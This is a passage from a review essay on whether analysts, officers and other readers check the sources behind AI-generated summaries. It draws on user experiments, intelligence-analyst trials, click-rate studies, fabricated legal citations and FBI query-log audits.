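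Yet participants used 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73% of the right ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but they still made many errors with the evidence open. The option to "do more research" may also have made them look more careful than they were, because it is an easy choice for anyone who is unsure. They chose it for more than a quarter of the right verdicts.

Warren and colleagues also varied the explanations. In the group with no real explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. But the first group was no better at rejecting wrong verdicts. People in that group used 36% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 32% and 39% in the other two, and the differences were not statistically significant. A defence ministry that judged its system by opening rates alone would therefore count removing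 the explanation as a success, even though it didn't help people catch more errors.

Everyone in the experiment had access to the documents, so it cannot show how many more errors people would have missed without them. The researchers also hid where the documents came from and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Several participants said this made the evidence hard to trust, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. A source descriptor of the kind Directive 206 provides for might have given them a better basis for judging the evidence.

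### Explanations that replace the source

A reader with little time may prefer an AI's account of the evidence to the evidence itself. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an early experiment in which 80 online workers checked factual claims using either a model's explanations or passages from a search engine. People relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations may be a poor substitute for reading the passages, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

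In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with a newer model. They gave 162 Americans a table of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly taken from three popular science articles. On average, 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched each entry, and the third saw an explanation that the researchers said came from a different AI checking the answer.

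| Support | Time per entry | Entries accepted | Overall accuracy | Wrong entries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | About 40% |

The last column is calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30% of entries were wrong. In the researchers' own comparison, people with the AI explanation also caught far fewer errors than either of the other groups, by more than one standard deviation in both cases. They gave the AI that had filled in the table the highest trust rating, 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 from people with the full article and 4.3 from people with the paragraphs.

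Overall accuracy hides most of this. The three groups' accuracy scores were close enough that the difference could be due to chance, because most entries were right and people with the AI explanation accepted nearly all of those. The problem grows as a system improves. If 94% of the statements in a brief are right, a reader who accepts everything without checking is 94% accurate but catches no errors. Anyone testing a military system should therefore report the share of errors that readers caught as a separate figure.

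This was a harsh test of AI checking because the researchers had instructed the second model to justify every entry, including the wrong ones. Even so, its output sometimes included arguments against a wrong entry. A model with neutral instructions would probably do better. The result is still a reason for caution at agencies that plan to use AI to review AI-assisted drafts, since a human reader may take the second model's approval to mean that someone has already checked the draft.

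Irons and colleagues left out the articles on which participants had mostly skipped the supporting material. Their figures therefore show how well people catch errors after looking at some of that material, but not how often they look, which would also matter in practice.

### Is it worth the effort?

One explanation for these results is that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) takes this idea from behavioural economics. On this account, people choose between accepting the AI's answer, checking it and doing the task themselves by weighing the effort each takes against its benefits. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier, but do little if it takes as much effort to check as the original task. Automation bias would then be partly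 a choice, which better design can change.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the related argument that an explanation improves a decision mainly when it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is right. An account of how the AI reached its answer may not make verification any easier.

A simple version of the cost-benefit account says that a reader will check a statement if

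p × d × L > c

Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the statement is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on the error, and c is the time and effort needed to check. If a staff officer thinks that 5% of statements are wrong, that a check would expose 70% of errors, and that an error would take an hour to put right, the expected benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.7 × 60, or about 2 minutes. For this officer, a 20-second look at a quoted passage is worthwhile, but a three-minute search through a long report is not.

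This account fits several results. People opened far more sources when the sources were in the same window than when they were on other websites, although the tasks also differed in other ways. In Warren's experiment, people who had an explanation opened fewer documents, as one would expect if they saw it as an easier way to get the same information. In Irons's experiment, people who used the paragraphs took less time than people who used the full article and caught at least as many errors.

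The AI explanations in that experiment are harder to fit to the formula. They were the quickest to read, but people who used them caught the fewest errors, probably because reading an explanation is not the same as checking the answer. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In the formula, an explanation can lower the reader's estimate of p without lowering the real chance of an error.

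This suggests a limit to the whole approach. Readers act on the risk they perceive, so they will rarely check a false statement that sounds right, however easy the check is. Kim's participants were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, a qualitative study of 22 data analysts, Gu and colleagues (2023) saw something similar among people with relevant skills. The analysts often began by following the steps the AI had taken, and turned to the data itself when something looked wrong. An operation log could support the first kind of check and a source link the second, but an error in a procedure that looks plausible might prompt neither.

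The experiments provide much less evidence about L, the loss from being wrong, because most participants received a fixed payment whatever they answered. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have opened more evidence because fact-checking felt more serious than trivia. But they also note an earlier experiment in which people clicked only about 7% of the time on health questions, though their own health was not at stake.

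An error in targeting can do enormous harm, so almost any check ought to be worthwhile, but the harm falls on the people in the building rather than on the officer who spends the three minutes checking. The officer's behaviour depends on the loss that the officer expects to bear, through conscience, professional pride or the risk of an inquiry. If nobody ever traces a bad strike back to an unopened link, the risk of an inquiry is close to zero. A log of which sources each person opened could raise that risk, though it might also encourage people to open documents just to be seen doing so.

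### Designs that change what people check

Showing the quoted passage beside the claim is the most promising design in these experiments because it makes checking easier and leaves the judgment to the reader. Its weakness is that software chooses the passage. If the passage omits a crucial qualification, the reader has less reason to open the full report and find it.

Irons found some evidence of this problem. For simple facts, such as the location of a study, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, people did best with the full text. They were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also slightly more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance. Most intelligence assessments combine information in this way, so a sensible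 interface would show the passage first and open the full document at the same place with one more click.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that lets readers unfold a citation in stages, from an excerpt to the source and then to the works the source cites. Participants opened the original papers more often with this interface than with a standard tool for chatting with documents, where the median was two papers, but this does not necessarily mean they caught more errors. Some people who used the standard tool treated its chatbot as a substitute for reading, and two asked it for evidence against the answer. The new interface was built to provide such evidence, which could help intelligence staff find reports that the AI left out.

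Layout also affects what a click means. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), 372 people wrote essays with an AI that showed its citations in one of several layouts. People whose citations were folded away clicked on the markers significantly more, about four times on average, because they had to click to see information that sidebars and footers already displayed. An inspector comparing operation logs from the two designs could easily conclude that the first group had checked more carefully. Before using clicks as evidence, an agency would need to know what each click revealed and how long the reader spent on it.

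Warnings are easier to add than a new interface but tend to have less effect. Blanchard and colleagues report that the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. For an image-recognition system, this might mean telling the analyst that it often confuses fuel lorries with missile carriers, instead of printing "verify all outputs" on every page. A specific warning raises the reader's estimate of p where the risk is higher, which a link alone does not do.

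It is uncertain how far these findings apply to military staff. Irons and colleagues think that professional data curators, who care about the result and know how their sources are laid out, might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. The same could be true of an imagery analyst reading imagery reports. But analysts and commanders also face deadlines that online experiments don't impose.

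## What analysts and officers do and say

Studies of working analysts and officers tend to be much smaller than the online experiments, and many record participants' opinions instead of which links or logs they open. They are still useful because a trained analyst may notice things a student or an online worker would miss.

The best of this evidence comes from watching people do a realistic task. Interviews and surveys show what people say they want or trust, which may differ from what they do at the end of a long shift. Recollections are the least reliable on details such as how long a check took, particularly when the person is anonymous or has a reputation to defend. But they are often the only accounts of real decisions, where an error could kill someone.

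Analysts have also had little time to form habits in using generative AI. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint study by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, reported that managers had banned or severely limited it. They worried about its technical limits and the lack of clear rules, and some doubted that it added much to the work of expert analysts. Analysts' statements about source checking before 2025 were therefore often predictions.

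### A scorecard for AI systems

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST) applies Directive 203's nine standards for human analysts to AI systems. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) propose rating a system from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. The standards include how well the system identifies its sources, explains uncertainty and offers alternatives.

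For example, a system that summarises reports can be rated "good" at separating evidence from results if it states how many reports a summary draws on, links to them, and comes with documents describing its data, model and purpose. The same system would score poorly on offering alternatives if it gave only one summary when the data were thin or noisy enough to justify several.

In this example, the system gets credit for having links even if nobody measures whether the linked reports support the summary or whether analysts open them. Blasch and colleagues illustrated the scorecard with three hypothetical cases, so they did not show whether a high score would make a difference to the system's users.

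### Twenty-three intelligence analysts

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023) tested this with practitioners in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*. Of the 177 specialists they recruited, 152 were airport security officers, who tried a face-matching system. Only 25 were intelligence analysts, all from the US Department of Homeland Security. Of these, 23 finished, more than half of whom had at least six years' experience.

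The analysts had about an hour to investigate a terrorist threat in an invented city called Vastopolis and write a 250-word report on its cause. An AI tool called READIT grouped a large set of fictional news articles by topic and summarised them. The researchers included several false trails, each suggesting a plausible but wrong explanation.

Eleven analysts received a full version of READIT, designed to score well on MAST. It showed the original articles beside the summaries and explained how the system worked. The other 12 received a stripped-down version with the summaries but not the original articles. This comparison comes close to testing whether access to sources helps analysts, although the full version also had better charts and other extra features.

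| Measure | Full version | Stripped version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for sourcing (1 to 4) | 3.27 | 2.50 | 0.05 |
| Credibility of results (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 4.44 | 0.033 |
| Perceived risk of using it (1 to 5) | 2.55 | 3.33 | 0.05 |
| Quality of the analyst's report | 2.82 | 3.33 | 0.505 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions had the same effect. Analysts with the full version found the results more credible and the tool less risky, but their reports were no better. Four researchers scored each report against the known answer, and the group that could not open any of the articles averaged slightly higher.

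The study included too few analysts for the gap in report quality to mean much. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about one point in favour of the full version to two points against it, so the result can't show that sources are useless. It does show that analysts' confidence in a tool can rise without any visible improvement in their work, much as trust rose in the online experiments when a link appeared.

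Reading the original articles was also unlikely to help much in this test, because Salehi and colleagues had improved READIT's outputs by hand and the traps were misleading articles, not false summaries of accurate ones. A link is most valuable when the summary is wrong, and the experiment was not designed to test that case.

Even the ratings for sourcing are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers asked analysts to rate each standard and gave them a description of the relevant features. Analysts with the full version read that they could view the underlying data, while the others read that their version showed only derived results. The first group would probably have given higher scores even if none of them had opened an article. Salehi and colleagues reply that a useful scorecard should give a higher score to a system built to meet it. That is fair if the aim is to validate the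 scorecard, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know whether analysts check the sources.

*PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a companion paper on how the team designed READIT, adds that analysts took about ten minutes longer with the full version. They may have spent the time reading the original articles or just exploring a busier screen. Salehi's team logged button clicks during the task, which might have shown which it was, but did not publish how often analysts opened the articles.

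Of the features examined in the companion paper, the tab explaining how READIT worked had the strongest link to higher trust, while the tab describing the documents had no notable link. This evidence is only tentative, because the study had 23 people and the analysis relied partly on the researchers' judgment of which features served which standard. Still, it would be slightly worrying if analysts took a well-written page about the system as a reason to trust its answers about Vastopolis.

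An earlier version of READIT shows why it matters who takes part in an evaluation. Forty-three members of the public rated it after watching a video description, without using it. The full design scored higher than the stripped-down one on eight of the nine standards. But pilot participants and the project's government partners suggested that it would not be a credible tool for working analysts, so the team redesigned it.

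### A check on the face-matching machine

The airport officers' results are less directly relevant to source links, but the sample was larger and each answer was clearly right or wrong. Officers decided whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They made an initial judgment, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. The full version also showed the AI's confidence and details of how it had been trained.

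Officers with the full version reported more trust in the system on one of two standard questionnaires and took about two seconds longer per pair. They were right 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The algorithm alone was right in around 60% of the difficult cases and more than 95% of the easy ones. Half the pairs were difficult, so its overall accuracy would have been roughly 78%.

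People who check faces professionally, and who had been warned that the algorithm could be wrong, did about as well as the algorithm alone. They may have corrected some of its mistakes and introduced others. This is a reason not to assume that adding a trained person to a military system makes it more accurate, even when that person looks at the evidence first.

### Five analysts and six false sentences

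A smaller trial came closer to testing source checking. Harrison, Evans and colleagues (*SummShaper*) showed analysts five AI summaries alongside the source documents at a 2024 summer programme run by the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University. Clicking a citation scrolled the document to the relevant line of text and drew a connecting line between the two, so analysts had little to do to check a claim except read the source.

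The researchers planted two false sentences in each of three summaries. In one, they wrote that the summer programme would build an AI able to predict geopolitical events with 90% accuracy. Five analysts took part over about a week, and the system logged what they did.

According to the report, the analysts noticed the false sentences "in many instances". One wrote that the system had generated information that was not in the original, and another found citations that led to irrelevant passages. If all five analysts completed every summary, they had 30 chances in total to spot a planted error, but Harrison and colleagues did not report how many errors the analysts caught or how many citations they opened. They presented the trial as a feasibility study, and it had no comparison group without links. Being asked to comment on the summaries may also have made the analysts more suspicious than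 they would be at work.

The written comments are more useful. One analyst liked the links because they could be used to judge how accurately each sentence reflected its source, but found that they interrupted the reading. Another said that when a sentence had several sources, it was hard to tell which one supported which part, so checking took longer. This is a practical objection to systems that attach several citations to every sentence, and it suggests that adding more links could lead to less checking.

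The second analyst proposed letting readers click on a sentence to request its source. The screen would be less crowded, and the requests would show which kinds of statement make analysts want to see the original. This is a good idea because a log of requests would be better evidence of an analyst's doubts than a log of clicks on links that are always visible. However, a reader would have to doubt a sentence before seeing whether it had a source.

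An analyst also wanted to see which sections a search had retrieved, including those that never reached the summary, and why it had retrieved them. An operation log could help if analysts could read it while working.

### What analysts ask for

Toniolo et al. (2023) interviewed analysts and ran a focus group with them before building CISpaces, a tool for recording evidence and arguments. The analysts said that the credibility of a hypothesis depends on where the information came from, who interpreted it, and how.

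CISpaces stores this history in the PROV format and lets analysts use it in an argument. In one invented case, people in a city are falling ill, and the analyst is considering whether contaminated tap water is the cause. One item states that emergency crews may be using the local supply. Its record leads back through an aid worker to a crisis report based on field observations and water samples, but the dates show that the report is a year old.

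The analyst can enter this as an objection, and the tool recalculates which explanations still hold. One of the three no longer does, because it depended on the crews using local water. A source link would have opened a real report that supported the claim, and many readers would have stopped checking at that point.

CISpaces also attaches standard questions to each type of argument, such as whether a supposed expert really is one. If a question goes unanswered, the tool can count that against the claim and show which conclusions would fail if the claim did. Most interfaces instead let a statement stand until somebody objects. Counting unanswered questions against a claim seems a promising way to get people to check it, though an analyst in a hurry could presumably answer carelessly.

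Toniolo et al. then evaluated the tool with subject-matter experts, asking mainly whether professional analysts would find it useful and adopt it. These are sensible questions for designers, but an analyst can want a full history of every item and still not read it. Toniolo et al. acknowledge that inspecting long chains of provenance takes a lot of mental effort.

British research reached a similar conclusion. *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (2022), from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), examined how far intelligence analysts could trust machine learning. It treated the need for explanation as dependent on the task. An analyst who uses a model to decide which thousand messages to read first needs different information from one who will quote its output in an assessment. This is persuasive, but it is evidence only about what analysts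 need, and it predates the wide use of chatbots.

Analysts may also want information that current systems cannot supply. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project at the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, starts from the problem that retrieval systems often do not show how uncertain their sources and answers are. An analyst who opens a link may therefore find the right document but no indication of how far to trust it.

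Checking early may not be enough either. *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories* (2025), a feasibility study from the same laboratory, recorded what analysts remembered of full texts a day after reading them. Their memories were comparable to automatic summaries, although the researchers thought their method needed work. If this result holds up, an analyst who read the original a day ago may remember little more than the AI's summary contains, and may need to open the original again.

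The REASON programme (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder, aims to build software that comments on an analyst's draft, suggesting further evidence and pointing out weak reasoning. Such a tool could draw attention to a contrary report that the draft doesn't cite. A trial should measure whether analysts read the suggested evidence before accepting or dismissing a comment, since they could come to rely on the software to find all the weaknesses.

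### What surveys of trust can show

Surveys reach more people than trials do. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has surveyed serving officers at American war colleges about their trust in military AI. The officers read descriptions of hypothetical systems that differed in features such as the degree of human oversight. Their answers can show what makes a system sound trustworthy to an officer, but they were judging only a description, with no target on the screen and no report to open. Wood and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Lushenko of how AI affects strategic-level decision-making in the US military.

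An officer's trust in a system could lead to more checking or less. Officers who distrust it might open every source, or ignore its output and open none, while those who trust it might open more sources than anyone else because they use it all day. Researchers need a record of behaviour as well as a survey to distinguish between these cases.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more.

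This pattern matters for armed forces introducing AI quickly, because a short course could move staff from healthy suspicion to excessive trust. But the respondents were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft in a picture is much simpler than judging a target from several reports. Military training might reduce the bias, or increase it if officers learn to act quickly on a system's output.

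Trained crews have followed a wrong recommendation in at least one well-known case. Salehi and colleagues recall that during the Iraq war, Patriot missile systems misidentified allied jets as enemy aircraft. Operators approved the recommendation to fire, and American and British aircrew died. Lives were at stake, but the operators had very little time.

### Marines in the Pacific and officers in Israel

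People who have used AI in operations describe very different amounts of checking. In MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (2025), James O'Donnell reported on Marines who had used AI during a deployment in the Pacific. One officer used it to translate and summarise foreign news, and another used it to help write daily and weekly intelligence reports. The second officer said that they still had to validate the sources, and that commanders had encouraged them to use AI because it saved time.

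The two remarks are slightly at odds. If AI cuts the time for a report from three hours to one, but proper validation takes two, the unit saves no time. It could still benefit if it validated only the important claims, or if summaries helped it find the right articles sooner. The Marines' account doesn't include the figures that would show which of these happened. It also concerns mostly open news sources, which anyone in the unit could read.

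In April 2024, Yuval Abraham published a very different account in the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said they were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind each identification.

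The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

If the officers' account is right, 20 seconds is too short to check sources properly. In Irons's experiment, people took an average of 46 seconds to check one table entry against a popular science article. In less than half that time, an officer could look at a name, a photograph or a summary, but could hardly read an intercept and consider what else it might mean.

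The officers were anonymous, and a recollection of "about 20 seconds" may be a vivid way of saying that the check was cursory. It may also describe only some staff in some weeks. A military statement about what the rules require is weak evidence of what officers did. Both accounts could be true if the rules required an independent examination and busy officers skipped it.

An operation log could help resolve this disagreement. If it recorded when an officer opened each target file, which underlying reports the officer viewed and when the target was approved, an investigator could check the two accounts against thousands of decisions. A short time between opening a file and approval would not prove carelessness, since a colleague might have done the work beforehand. But if the log had no record of anyone opening the underlying reports, it would be hard to argue that staff had examined each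 target independently, unless they had done so on another system.

Abraham's sources also said that the military approved broad use of the system after an earlier check of a few hundred of its results suggested it was right about 90% of the time. A sample like this can be a reasonable way to assess a system as a whole. But it still leaves about a one in ten chance that the system is wrong about an individual target, and only checking that person's file can reduce that risk.

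### Warnings from inside the profession

Intelligence practitioners have been debating these pressures in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, argues that analysts may give AI text too much weight because it sounds authoritative, and may accept it uncritically when rushed or overloaded. Pfaff recommends marking which parts of a product came from AI, recording the prompts, and using audit logs and later reviews to find out when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

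The essay offers no measurements. It cites a 2024 study from the university that describes intelligence work as a social process, in which analysts ask questions and coordinate their assessments. An analyst who doubts a report may ask the colleague who wrote it in person instead of opening the link. This can be the better check, but a log or a count of clicks would miss it. Pfaff also worries that junior analysts who draft with AI will have fewer exchanges with their mentors. They would then lose both a source of correction and a way to learn what a weak source looks like.

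In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms that reward speed and easily readable output gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. Edmondson says these pressures rarely cause an immediate error. That would make them hard to detect, because a unit could cut back on source checking for months and notice only that it was producing more.

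Other practitioners worry more about moving too slowly. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, calls for radical changes in how the agencies work and warns that they could otherwise become obsolete. This concern is valid, since even a perfectly checked report is useless if it arrives after the decision. The two essays are compatible if agencies can speed up the search for evidence without cutting the time for judging it, but managers have to deliberately choose to do this.

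*After the Intelligence Cycle*, published in The Cipher Brief by practitioners who are building a commercial intelligence programme, proposes giving readers a searchable record of an analyst's judgments as well as the conclusion. The practitioners say that finished documents now omit the alternatives the analyst considered and the biases weighed in each source. They would record each judgment, with its source, as the analyst makes it, and keep it unaltered so that others can later compare it with events.

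Such a record would come much closer to giving reasons than an ordinary operation log does. The writers want those reasons to come from human analysts, and refuse to rely on a model's account of its own reasoning. But analysts can rationalise too. One who accepted an AI summary in seconds could record a respectable reason, and the entry would look the same as one written after an hour's reading. The writers acknowledge that their approach does not yet have a long track record.

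The Cipher Brief opinion article *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* argues that intelligence agencies must bring methodological rigour to work that others may optimise for speed and scale. But rigour is hard to demonstrate on a form. A ticked "sources checked" box would prove little, because it takes a second to tick and doesn't show what the analyst did.

### What reaches the commander

Little can be inferred about commanders from evidence about analysts, or the reverse, because analysts read sources as part of their job and commanders have staff to do it for them. If intelligence is a form of delegation, as Martin describes it, its purpose is to let commanders rely on the service.

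A commander would often be wrong to do otherwise. A general who opens a single intercept may not know, as the analyst does or should, that the speaker is a habitual liar or that a word has a local meaning. Most commanders therefore need to know how reliable the analyst's assurance is, and that depends on checking they do not see.

Suppose a staff brief has 40 statements, nine of which their sources do not support. An analyst opens ten sources chosen at random and notices 70% of the mismatches among them. On average, the analyst catches between one and two of the nine. The analyst can then truthfully tell the commander that staff have checked the brief against its sources, even though about seven unsupported statements remain. A more modest assurance, such as "I opened the sources for the three statements your decision depends on", would be much more useful.

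In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the British government on intelligence that draws on AI, CETaS recommended presenting technical information to senior decision-makers in layers. The assessment itself should be understandable to someone without technical training, with further details about the system's performance and limits available on request. CETaS also called for training for both decision-makers and analysts.

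This is sensible, since a page of error rates would not help most ministers or generals. But the second layer helps only if somebody asks for it, just as a source link helps only if somebody clicks it. A decision-maker who does not know that AI shaped a judgment has no reason to ask. In the case of the Chinese ship, the layers would have helped only if the first one had disclosed the chatbot's role.

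Lower headquarters have less time to check analysis. War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* describes a dispute within the US Army over whether formal analytic standards suit units preparing for local battles, whose commanders need answers quickly. The article argues that the standards do suit them, because they guard against the biases that intuition brings at every level. Even if that is right, a battalion's intelligence section has fewer people to check its work than a national agency has, and may have only minutes to do so.

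Some decision-makers have begun to query intelligence directly, without going through an analyst. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* says that platforms such as Osiris, a US system for open-source intelligence, are beginning to let policymakers do this. The article concludes that trusted human judgment will become more valuable as information moves faster. Commanders could also bypass analysts in a military headquarters where they share a platform with their staff, as US Central Command does with Maven.

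Direct access improves transparency, because a commander who asks a question can see the links in the answer. But it may also reduce checking, because the commander takes over a task that used to belong to a trained analyst, usually with less time and less knowledge of the sources. If the commander doesn't open the links, the sources may go unchecked.

### A trial within reach

None of these studies reports how often working analysts or commanders open the sources behind an AI's statements, or what share of false statements they catch with and without links. Salehi's and Harrison's teams both logged what analysts did on screen during their trials. If those logs still exist, counting the documents analysts opened would take little work, but the count would cover only 28 people.

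A proper trial need not be very large. Suppose an agency wants to know whether showing the source beside each statement raises the share of planted errors that analysts catch from 40% to 60%. By the usual formula, each group would need about 97 chances to catch an error for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ten analysts per group would be just enough if each read briefs containing ten errors in total. But some analysts are more careful than others, so ten answers from one analyst are less informative than ten from different analysts, and about 20 analysts per group would be safer. Salehi's team found 23 volunteers despite being unable to pay them, and an agency could assign people.

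The agency would have to set realistic deadlines and avoid telling analysts that it was testing how well they check. It should also plant different kinds of errors, including a summary that leaves out a contrary report, since links are least likely to expose omissions. Commanders would need a separate trial, because the important measure for them is whether they ask the analyst a question that reveals the error. They are harder to recruit, but armed forces already run staff exercises in which planted false reports would not be unusual.

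## What usage records and audits show

Even good trials give participants a task and often make them feel watched. Records of ordinary use show what people do without these influences. The public records come mostly from websites, courts and the FBI, so each needs some interpretation before it can be applied to military intelligence.

### How often the public opens a source

*Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) measured how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in spring 2019. The study excluded anyone who edited articles, so the data cover casual readers only. On pages with linked references, readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile. Nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million web addresses cited.

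Readers clicked on references more than twice as often in short articles (0.68%) as in otherwise similar long ones (0.27%), and they clicked less when an article grew longer. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly follow references when the article lacks the information they want. Many of the few clicks were therefore probably attempts to learn more rather than to check sources.

Such a low rate is less of a problem for Wikipedia because it has so many readers, and its editors check articles separately. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people use the site, reports more than 14 million reference clicks in a month. An intelligence brief might have ten readers. If each opened references as rarely as Wikipedia's desktop readers do, there would be about a 95% chance that nobody opened any.

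The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages, although 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

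The comparison does not prove that summaries caused the drop. Questions and longer searches produce summaries more often, and people who make such searches may click less anyway. Pew also repeated each search in April to check whether it produced a summary, so some users may have seen something different in March. The 1% figure doesn't depend on a comparison, so the first problem affects it less, but it still dates from early 2025.

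Analysts who are answerable for a product probably follow source links far more often than these rates indicate. They have to supply endnotes and may have to defend them to a reviewer, while someone who looks up an actor's age loses little if the answer is wrong.

The rates also measure different things. Researchers studying websites count page views, including many quick glances, while an agency needs to know whether anyone checked the important statements before the product went out. An analyst who opened only the two sources behind a key judgment would have a low click rate but might still have done the most useful check available. A commander reading a finished brief may behave more like the public, though that is a guess. The public data do show that people can ignore almost all links when they aren't required to open them.

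### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers are a closer match for analysts. They are responsible for what they file, a court can punish them for false statements, and the judge and the opposing side can look up the cases they cite. Some courts now state the duty to check explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

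Even so, many court filings cite cases that an AI system invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such filings. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. According to Vaquill, a legal technology company, the database had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. That was roughly three times the 712 decisions that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported in late December 2025.

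The database counts only failures that somebody found. It doesn't provide a failure rate, because nobody has a reliable figure for how many filings used AI. The 2,184 cases would be about 1% of 200,000 such filings, but about 0.01% of 20 million. The database also leaves out invented cases that lawyers caught before filing and those that courts missed.

The growth in listed cases is just as hard to interpret. More lawyers are using AI, judges know what to look for, and more people know where to report a case, though lawyers may also have become more careless. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* notes that the list is crowd-sourced and can't be definitive. Some of the parties in it were representing themselves, without a lawyer's training or professional duties.

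The cases show that a duty to check, an accessible source and the risk of public embarrassment are sometimes not enough to make people check. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* notes that such filings have continued despite court orders on AI, ethics opinions and training courses. Specialised software hasn't eliminated the problem either. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that retrieval-based legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time.

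An invented case is also among the easiest errors to catch, because a search for its name finds nothing. An intelligence system that can link only to documents in its own collection should make few such errors. Its typical error would be to cite a real report that does not support the claim, which a reader can notice only by opening and understanding the report.

Intelligence work also has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find the other side's mistakes and can read the same published cases. Nobody has that role for a classified assessment unless the organisation creates it. If analysts failed to check as often as lawyers do, far fewer of their failures would be discovered.

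### What the FBI had to log

The most detailed public evidence on operation logs that overseers read comes from Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies inevitably collect messages to and from Americans too, and FBI staff can search part of this material by name, phone number or email address.

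These audits cover surveillance data, not battlefield analysis. They check whether an employee was allowed to run a search, but not whether the employee understood the results or checked a source before relying on them. They are relevant because they show what happened over several years when outsiders began to read a secretive organisation's logs.

The main account is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). To be lawful, a search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make success reasonably likely, and be no broader than necessary. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers found growing numbers of searches that did not meet this standard. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to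 a congressional campaign.

In 2018 the court that oversees the programme ruled that the FBI's procedures, as carried out, were unlawful, partly because the FBI did not require staff to record why they searched for information about an American. Without that record, nobody could easily tell afterwards whether a search had been justified. The CIA and the National Security Agency already required a written explanation.

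It took several attempts to get a useful record:

- In 2019 the FBI began requiring a reason before staff could see the results, but let them choose one from a menu. The court later doubted that this amounted to a statement of facts.
- In autumn 2021 staff had to write the reason in their own words. Some found ways to see the results without doing so.
- From September 2023 staff had to write the reason before the search would run.

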